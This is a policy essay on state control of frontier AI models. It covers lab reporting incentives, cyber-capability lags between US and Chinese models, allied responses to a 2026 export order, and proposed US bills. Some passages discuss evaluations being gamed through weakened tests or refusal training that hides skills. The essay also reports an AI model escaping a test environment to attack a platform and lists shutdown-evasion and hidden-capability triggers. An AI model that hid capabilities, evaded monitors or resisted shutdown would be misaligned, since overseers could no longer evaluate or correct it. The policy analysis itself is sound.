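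The June episode probably made labs think officials were more likely to discover what they didn't report. Amazon researchers took their finding about Fable 5 to the White House even though Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic. But the episode also made reporting look riskier, because a weakness that Anthropic considered minor led to a worldwide shutdown. A lab might conclude that it should report a weakness because officials will find out anyway, or that it should do more to hide it.

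A lab's calculation about whether to report a flaw leaves out the harm to others unless a court makes the lab pay for it. If the lab says nothing and criminals find the same flaw, a power company and its customers bear most of the damage. The calculation also assumes that the lab knows the odds. In late June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. If so, a lab can only guess whether a report carries a 10% or a 60% chance of restrictions.

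A lab deciding whether to report an ability also has to consider timing. A rival may find the same ability next month and report it first, while a lab that reports early may earn trust that helps its next model. Engineers within the lab would also disagree. Some would insist on reporting whatever the consequences, and others would prefer never to run the test.

Labs reported dangerous abilities in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses they had found in encryption, and OpenAI publicly gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating months after officials had restricted GPT-5.6. This is evidence against the idea that labs routinely hide their best models' skills, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because an impressive hacking result is also good advertising and successful concealment would leave no public record. Labs seem to have been more guarded about policy.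 Industry representatives told Politico that they hesitated to press the White House for answers for fear that it would impose export controls on them.

### What a lab could gain

Labs may also have reasons to want the state involved. Bostrom describes a version of his plan in which governments give one leading company subsidies, tax breaks and exemptions from competition law, restrict its rivals' access to chips, and promise not to nationalise it. The company could then borrow cheaply and buy its competitors. If several labs remained, a costly approval process could still protect them from newcomers.

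Defence companies are already in a similar position. Lockheed Martin has private shareholders, but the government is its main customer and places officials in its plants to monitor production. Bostrom thinks AI labs would be a more tempting political target than defence companies, because they may make enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for lost jobs.

Income from government contracts matters less to a lab than the protection the government can offer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, more than eighty times the maximum its two-year Pentagon agreement could have paid. Intelligence agencies can warn a lab about foreign spies and help it vet staff, which a private security team can't fully replace. A company that puts a rated government order first has legal protection against customers whose service suffers. A lab that owes hundreds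 of billions of dollars for computing power might also value a government guarantee in a bad year, though in jhallard's scenario the government demands board seats in return.

A lab that cooperates with the government can also win business from a rival. Roytburg reports that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. That work went to companies willing to supply the Pentagon.

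Labs' public statements show more support for formal rules than for discretionary government control. A trade group that represents several of them told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process", and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes uncertainty as a central concern for the industry. Anthropic wants a statute that would let the government block unsafe models. A formal process or a statute would limit officials as well as labs. Sam Altman's complaint about the GPT-5.6 delay suggests that OpenAI was much less happy with being subject to officials' discretion.

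A lab also has to trust the government to keep its promises. A president who can reimpose an export order at will can withdraw a subsidy or a guarantee just as easily. The unpredictability that frightens investors therefore also makes such support worth less to a lab.

### Safety work

Fear of state control could damage safety work even if labs keep training models and reporting on them. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI security, notes that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's capabilities to satisfy regulators. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways to do this, such as putting little effort into tests, skipping them, or giving outside testers a weaker version of the model. The table separates these predictions from what labs have done and promised.

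| | Observed in 2026 | Stated by labs | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | OpenAI published alarming results | Anthropic promised staff and computing power for government tests | Labs test less, or less thoroughly |
| The abilities themselves | OpenAI built a specialised security model | Both companies say defenders need these skills | Labs train out skills that attract control |
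| Safeguards | Anthropic added a stricter filter after the June order | Anthropic says perfect resistance to bypasses is not possible today | Labs weaken them for the state and strengthen them for the public |
| Foreign researchers | The June order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models | Anthropic objected to the order | Labs keep non-citizens away from their best models |

The most welcome effect of the threat of requisition would be for labs to train hacking skills out of their models, because those models would be less dangerous in anyone's hands. This would be difficult, since hacking skills seem to come with general programming ability. A lab could more easily train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it look safe in a test while the skills remain. Testers therefore need a version without refusals, like the one OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute.

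The two main government actions against Anthropic pushed its safeguards in opposite directions. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its use of Claude, while Commerce blocked Fable 5 because its safeguards seemed too weak. A lab can satisfy both by selling a tightly filtered model to the public and a looser one to the state. Stricter public safeguards still cost money. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, and admits that this hurts it with customers. Mowshowitz lists the rule among the company's third-quarter commercial problems. The threat of another ban gives Anthropic a reason to keep the rule anyway.

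The same threat could make labs less willing to hear about weaknesses. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that the normal response is to tell the company and let it fix the fault. If a researcher's report can instead lead to a worldwide ban, a lab has a reason to let fewer outsiders test its models, or to make testers promise not to tell anyone else what they find. Either would make discovery less likely in the example above, which would weaken the lab's reason to report.

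Restricting foreign researchers would be a simple precaution against another order like June's. That order covered Anthropic's own employees, so a lab with citizens-only teams could keep working on its best model if Commerce issued a similar one. However, fewer people would be looking for the model's faults.

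## How control of a model changes relations between states

Supporters of state control over a model argue that it denies rivals a weapon. Critics reply that taking a model for state use speeds up an arms race, and that cutting off foreign users drives allies to other suppliers. The events of 2026 suggest that control denies rivals that weapon for months at best. There is little sign that it sped up the arms race, which had already begun, and allies complained loudly but still asked for American models.

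### How long denial lasts

A state can deny rivals a model's abilities only if those rivals have nothing as good, cannot soon build or download an equivalent, and cannot steal the original. Denial also has to delay rivals long enough for defenders to make good use of the time.

In July 2026 Chinese models were clearly behind American ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes British and American government tests of a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Testers gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 turned none. On The Last Ones, the simulated network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. But in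 one of ten attempts it finished the whole network, which no model before Mythos Preview had done.

The gap depends on the task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 4 months behind on short tasks and almost 7 months behind on simulated networks. With task length doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, these lags correspond to:

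2^(4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8

The leading models could therefore complete tasks roughly two to three times as long as those a rival's models could complete, but the rival would still have a weaker cyber weapon.

Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, and that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of finding known vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), written by Anthropic researchers, found that it could build complete exploits without human help, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing a free competitor as dangerous. Anyone could download the model by the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight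 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is less alarming, since a lag of that size would put GLM-5.3 below Mythos Preview overall.

According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used the delay to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 worked backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, it built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who loaded a web page. The months gained by denying access are therefore much less useful if updates reach users slowly.

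Anthropic gained those months by restricting its own model, without any order from the state. An order would have added little against China, because a Beijing lab that trains its own models does not need Anthropic's. The exception is distillation (training on another model's answers). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, and suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results fit the accusation. That is plausible, because a distilled model learns little about skills that the original refuses to show. If so, Anthropic's safeguards were already keeping some cyber capability from Moonshot.

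A state denied access to a model could gain its capabilities much faster by stealing it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways of stealing a model and concluded that labs could not yet stop the most capable states. A government that requisitioned a copy would give thieves a second target.

Rivals can also find the same flaws without access to the model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that human researchers can already find many of the bugs that Mythos finds, and that the security firm Aisle claimed its own system beat Mythos in several tests. It also quotes a technology executive who thinks China lacks the chips to compete at the frontier. But a chip shortage limits training new models more than running existing ones, and any government can afford to run thousands of long attacks. By AISI's figures,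 a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese models.

### A race between governments

The argument that taking a model provokes a race rests on the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. A state arms itself to feel safer, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn, and everyone ends up in more danger. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

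A model that finds zero-days fits the second condition almost perfectly. If the NSA runs such a model, it may be using it to fix flaws in American power stations or to find a way into Chinese ones, and the work looks the same until someone reports a flaw or exploits it. The Chinese government can see only that an agency known for breaking into foreign networks has acquired a better tool. When American officials call these models "cyber weapons", they make China more likely to assume hostile intent, and a secret seizure would look even worse if it leaked.

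The argument also requires the rival to respond by going faster than it would have gone anyway, and the evidence for this is thin. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*, reports the company's statement that China "cannot afford to wait". The company unveiled its system on 25 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order, but it must have started work earlier, and it had a product to sell. It also cited the flaws Mythos kept finding, which would have worried it whether or not a state controlled the model.

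State control might still change how a rival uses its chips. A rival government that fears an imminent cyberattack can move computing power from commercial models to military ones, or spend more on stealing the model. Either response would make the rivalry more dangerous without speeding up anyone's research.

A 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicts that rivals would use sabotage. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would sit and watch another acquire AI strong enough to dominate it. A threatened state could respond in stages:

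1. Spy on the project.
2. Sabotage it covertly, for example by having hackers or insiders corrupt a training run.
3. Openly attack the power or cooling of its data centres through computer networks.
4. Bomb the data centres.

If every state knows that its rivals can sabotage its AI projects, none has much to gain from trying to dominate the others through AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think this situation already exists to some extent. To make it more stable, they want states to specify what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough to know that no state is seeking dominance.

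"Superintelligence Strategy" warns the United States against a secret crash programme like the Manhattan Project because China would notice it and respond. Requisitioning several labs and merging them into one military project would closely resemble such a programme. Copying a single finished model for the NSA probably would not, because it would create no new capability.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that a rival might not notice decisive progress in time to stop it. Satellite photographs can reveal missile silos but not a better training method. Sabotage also only delays a project, which is a much lighter penalty than the destruction a country would face for starting a nuclear war. If a state keeps copies of its model in five places and a saboteur has an independent 80% chance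 of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The state can make new copies from any that survives.

In another 2025 response, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected to the comparison with nuclear weapons because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, while MAIM requires a state to strike first. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a far worse war than the one the attacker was trying to avoid. Supporters can answer that covert sabotage is cheaper and less provocative than bombing, and that repeated delays may be enough. That answer is stronger for a training run that takes months than for a finished model with offensive cyber capability, which would also help its owner find and repair the weaknesses that saboteurs rely on.

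### What allies did after the shutdown

The June order applied the same restrictions to a British bank as to a Russian spy agency. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had previously given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Mythos Preview. Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

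Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies met at Evian in France three days after the order. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said Europeans would not buy American models if Washington could "just flip the switch" overnight. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, asked for "broad and inclusive" access. Al Jazeera quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to diversify. A spokesperson for the European Commission said that security measures should not discriminate against partners.

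France went furthest in acting on the complaint. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* (Bergen and Nussbaum) reports that on 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on models from the French lab Mistral. He added that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French company to replace the American software firm Palantir. Cohere, a Canadian lab, reported a "huge" number of enquiries. Florian Douetteau, who runs the French company Dataiku, said no reasonable business could still rely on a single model based in another country.

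Some of this would have happened without the order, which gave politicians a vivid example of a risk they had already been describing. Earlier in the year, Carney had called for a coalition of "middle powers", including Britain, Japan and South Korea. Mistral was already in talks to nearly double its valuation before the shutdown, and governments rarely take as little as four days to choose software. Palantir said its French contract, renewed in late 2025, remained in force.

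The same governments were also trying to get closer to American labs. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) describes talks on a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries a way around the restrictions. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (The National, 2026) reports that European leaders planned to lobby for Europe's inclusion and stay out of the feud between Trump and Anthropic. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) concludes that members intend to pursue independence and cooperation at once. Pursuing both makes sense because hospitals need protection now, while new European data centres take years to build. DW cites the German economist Clemens Fuest's estimate that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States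 and 15% for China.

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. One reason an American official gave was "Because they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a report in the Telegraph. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that Britain was preparing to call for international regulation. The institute regained access within weeks, but the episode showed that a request from Washington could end that access at any time.

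The shutdown also did not stop other governments from signing agreements with Washington. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports that in November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks linked to China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) counts nine partners and says the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

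American companies could still lose sales. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers worldwide adopting their best models. RANE, a risk consultancy, warned in late June that the restrictions might hand foreign sales to Chinese competitors. Chinese open-weight models appeal to buyers who fear a shutdown because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. Customers worried about Washington may therefore choose Z.ai over Mistral. Z.ai encouraged this. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted models like Mythos and said small security teams should have such tools too.

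Eighteen days was too short for most organisations to replace a supplier. Many will probably keep the American model and pay for a second one as a backup. American labs would then lose some revenue and influence but stay in the market.

### China's own levers

China can learn about software flaws without seizing a model. A regulation in force since September 2021 requires companies that supply software or network equipment in China to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. It also forbids anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

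The ministry pressured companies even where the duty to report did not clearly apply. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the foreign maintainers of Log4j, a program used in millions of systems, about a very serious flaw. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, but the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly informed the government.

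Western researchers suspect that Chinese spies read the reports. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a paper by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, traces how the ministry shares the reports with China's cyber emergency centre. Spies could see them there because the centre's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers had used more zero-days during the rule's first year, and called the rule a likely cause. This evidence is circumstantial because it does not link any attack to a reported flaw.

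AI makes China's rule on reporting product flaws more valuable to Beijing. A company that uses an American model to find 500 flaws in a product it sells in China may have to report them all within two days, long before it can fix them. Giving defenders better tools could therefore also supply China's intelligence services with unfixed flaws, depending on how fully foreign companies comply. The NSA's December proposal to see code-breaking discoveries first would give Washington a similar advantage in a narrower field.

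China can restrict exports of AI too. In 2020, while the United States was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation, to its list of technologies that need an export licence. Its requisition law is harder to use in peacetime because it requires a formal decision to mobilise.

Axios reports that Z.ai itself held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. Fasano and colleagues still bypassed the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques. If Beijing required licences for such releases, it would do more to keep offensive cyber capabilities from criminals than another American order against an American lab would. But Chinese labs would lose the main thing that attracts foreign users to their models.

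### What one state could promise another

Advance notice of a cut-off would be the easiest promise to make. In June, Anthropic's foreign customers had no warning. Washington could promise allied governments and their hospitals, banks and utilities 30 days' notice, while keeping the power to cut off named suspects immediately. An ally would know whether notice had arrived, so it could verify the promise without inspectors. But it could not enforce the promise, and it would discover a breach only when the model stopped working.

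Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* says the "trusted partners" discussed at Evian could be countries or companies. The choice affects who decides which defenders get access to the model. If Washington approves companies one by one, it can favour some of an ally's banks over others. If it approves countries, each government can decide which of its own institutions need the model most, but Washington has to trust that government to keep the model away from spies and criminals.

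Testing the model it received could help an ally judge whether it got the version it was promised, but could not reveal whether the NSA has a better one. Suppose the United States promises the later version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the ally's testers see only 3 successes in 10. If the true success rate were 60%, a result that bad or worse would occur about 5% of the time, so the ally would have good reason to ask questions. The leaders at Evian agreed to share "impartial evaluations", which would give the testers results to compare with their own.

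A promise not to use a model for attacks would be almost impossible to verify. An inspector would need to see what an intelligence agency had asked the model, and no agency would allow that.

States could more credibly promise to report the flaws they find to the people who can repair them. An agency could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw on the day it finds it and reveal the details after the repair, as Anthropic did with its own discoveries. Outsiders could then check how long each repair took, though not whether the agency had kept other flaws secret.

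Even an incomplete list of reported flaws would give a rival some evidence of intent, because an agency that reports a zero-day gives up the chance to attack with it. If the NSA reported hundreds of serious flaws in software that both Americans and Chinese use, Beijing would have evidence of defensive intent that it could check by installing the patches. The G7's framework leaves China out, so the United States has no agreed way to offer China a promise to report flaws or to ask for one in return.

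## Who should hold the power, and under what limits

In June 2026 the commerce secretary took two models off the market by letter, and no statute set how long the removal could last or what a lab had to do to end it. Some critics want the state to hold the most capable models itself. Others want Congress to pass a law that lets the government stop a release, with clear tests and a right of appeal. The Trump administration prefers voluntary cooperation, with its existing powers in reserve, and a fourth group opposes any control before release.

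### One state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for a state-led project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AI to surpass humans at nearly everything by about 2030 and to decide wars. He argued that a start-up could not protect such a system from Chinese spies and that a private chief executive should not command it. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would draw the leading labs into one project and move their core researchers into a secure facility. He thought the labs could work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without the government owning them. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

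*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues from the left for outright state ownership, describing AI as a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". Some readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he replied that he wanted the companies confiscated, and suggested giving their owners "$20 and bus fare".

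If a model really is a weapon, it is odd for a company's board to decide who gets it. Voters can remove a government but not a board. A single government project could also slow down without a domestic rival overtaking it, which no lab can do alone.

But merging the labs would leave one president in control of the country's only frontier models. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought tentatively concluded in 2024 that this concentration of power made a single Western project a bad idea. They thought the project's effects on security and on the race with China could go either way. Ackerman objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the "Security State", but nationalising them, as he proposes, could hand their models to it.

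In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The finances alone are very different. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat more than $30 billion in today's money, and its product had one customer. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power and relies on private customers and investors to fund it. A state project would have to replace that money or keep selling commercially.

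The US government has lately preferred buying stakes in companies to seizing them. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts government stakes in 40 companies, acquired in little over a year, and calls them bids for control without an exit strategy. The first was a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which made the government its largest shareholder. Much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants the government had already promised Intel. A similar stake in an AI lab could give officials influence over its models without a requisition and with little new money.

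### A legal power to stop a release

Members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July 2026. The first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would make the largest developers keep the technical means to shut their models down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown or a milder step after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

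- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in economic damage.
- The model hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill would therefore not cover a model that can find zero-days but has not yet misbehaved. It also would not cover Fable 5 as it stood in June, when officials were worried about a weak safeguard rather than an incident. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* presents the bill as a response to an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and attacked a platform for sharing models. Lawyers could argue over whether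 the bill would cover even that incident, because it began in a test and ended outside one.

The bill sets no time limit on an order. A lab has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but asking does not suspend the order, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. The lab can also go to the D.C. Circuit. Defying an order can cost a lab $20 million a day.

The second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would let the commerce secretary restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property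 damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons, and lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding. Every order must include the conditions that would end it. The lab can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. One provisional and one final order together last up to 135 days, or nearly four and a half months. Open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind frontier models in cyber tasks, so a single round of orders could cover most of the period in which blocking a model is useful.

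The FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic a good defence in June. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available", and Anthropic had found that weaker models could produce the same results without any bypass. But the bill would rule out other legal routes only for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could still use export law, as it did in June, by saying that it was acting against foreign military intelligence.

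The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but it wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override for every such restriction, whatever its legal basis. It does not say how long a temporary restriction could last.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the government should be involved before an emergency. Stanton (2026) describes the plan in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the lab, if any of these posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". A "well-defined administrative process" would guard against arbitrary and secret decisions. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days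 before using a much stronger model to help build its successors.

"Unacceptable risk" is a vaguer test than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power to block but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because people know so little about how to measure these risks. He still prefers such judgements to letting companies weigh the dangers of their own products.

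A statute is appealing because officials can act within hours and must then explain themselves. Its main weakness is that it depends on an agency having the staff and tools to test models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made the same point about another proposal, under which labs could release a model if federal testers missed their deadline.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop US states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Bullock (2026, *Congress Should Do Something*) thought another federal bill, the Great American AI Act, was the best framework so far but would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

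Neither House bill is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January, when both would lapse. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might now cooperate.

### Cooperation, with the law in reserve

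Supporters of the administration's approach can say that it already works. Labs showed officials their models and reported weaknesses in encryption without any new law, and officials can tailor a request to one model's faults. The approach can also become stricter later. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing system but creates the benchmark that mandatory licensing would need.

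The weak point is a lab that refuses to cooperate. Amodei writes that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts the cooperative companies, noting that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his own company was winning it. A lab that refuses and then receives an export order has none of the protections in the FRONTIER Act.

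Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the president should do more to protect labs, and that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. This would address part of Aschenbrenner's concern without a state project. It would not settle who decides on releases, since a well-guarded lab can still sell a dangerous model.

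### No control before release

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, contrasts AI models with drugs, whose risks can be measured in trials because their chemistry is fixed. A model responds to a nearly unlimited range of requests, and even its developers cannot predict every failure. Lyons argues that official approval would give "at most a false sense of security", while the cost of getting it would keep start-ups out. Lyons would rely instead on companies' concern for their reputations, citing Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, and on lawsuits when a model does harm. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control or state ownership.

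Lyons is right that a test cannot prove a model safe, but if the model's developer cannot predict its failures either, that is also a reason to doubt self-policing. Anthropic's restraint did not bind Z.ai, which let anyone download GLM-5.3. Lawsuits are a poor remedy for cyberattacks because the victim would have to trace an anonymous attack to one model and show that the lab had been careless. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that obeying a new AI law should not protect a lab from being sued.

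### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long | Review | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | An incident has occurred | No limit | The same secretary; the D.C. Circuit | No provision |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Hearing, then courts; Congress receives each order | None in the sponsor's summary |
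| Amodei's plan | Government | Risk assessments and mandatory tests | Left to legislation | A defined administrative process | Not among the five principles |
| Center for American Progress | President | Left to legislation, with mandatory disclosure | Temporary | Courts, perhaps Congress | Not mentioned |
| Just Security list (Feldman and colleagues) | President | Depends on the law behind each measure | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Depends on the law or contract |

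The Constitution probably does not require the government to compensate a lab for a short ban, so under these plans an agency could block a model without paying anything. That makes it easier to block a model on weak evidence. But if the government paid for every ban, a lab could earn money from a model that was too dangerous to sell. Congress could avoid both problems by paying labs only when an order turns out to have been unjustified.

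Full nationalisation at the market price would cost far more, since Anthropic alone was valued at $965 billion in May. Paying Ackerman's $20 instead would need a constitutional amendment.

### Guarding and running a model

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the state being better at keeping secrets than a lab. RAND's study showed that labs are vulnerable, but the government's record is poor too. Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, the agency most likely to hold a requisitioned model. Within weeks, attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used one of those tools in WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals.

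The state has an even weaker claim to be better at running a frontier AI project, since no agency has trained a frontier model. Even the Manhattan Project relied on companies, and DuPont built and ran its plutonium works for costs plus a fee of one dollar. A state AI project would probably consist of the labs' staff working under government guard. The government can provide much of that protection without taking ownership.

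### Abuse against critics and rivals

The risk of abuse is real, given Judge Lin's finding of retaliation against Anthropic, though the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that some restrictions are not punishments. The Center for American Progress says a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

The two bills reduce this risk only partly, because under both, a member of the president's cabinet decides. The FRONTIER Act requires the commerce secretary to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but the secretary appoints that official and can ignore the advice. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a different kind of limit. It would place federal examiners inside labs but confine them to national security matters, with no say over content or business decisions.

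A state project would be the most open to abuse. A company that loses one customer can look for others, and a critic refused by one lab can go to another, but neither would have an alternative if the state ran the only model.

### How fast the danger moves

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer. A model can already break into a hardened test network in less than a day, so a government that waited for a full hearing might act too late. This is a good argument for letting the government issue a provisional order first and hold the hearing afterward, but not for orders that have no end date or can't be appealed.

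Officials often have more time than they seem to in an emergency, as they did with Fable 5, whose safeguards they had helped to test. Rasser (2026) calls for intermediate options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, and both bills provide some. The Kill Switch Act would let officials suspend particular accounts, and the FRONTIER Act would let them restrict particular users, purposes or channels. In June, Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to block requests for security work until it repaired the filter, without affecting the hospital or the law firm.

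### Secret evidence in court

Federal judges can read classified evidence without a security clearance, and they have handled disputes like these before. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, and in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. Courts can also rule quickly, as the Supreme Court did in January 2025 when it upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership a week after hearing the case. The government had filed secret evidence, but the justices relied only on the public record.

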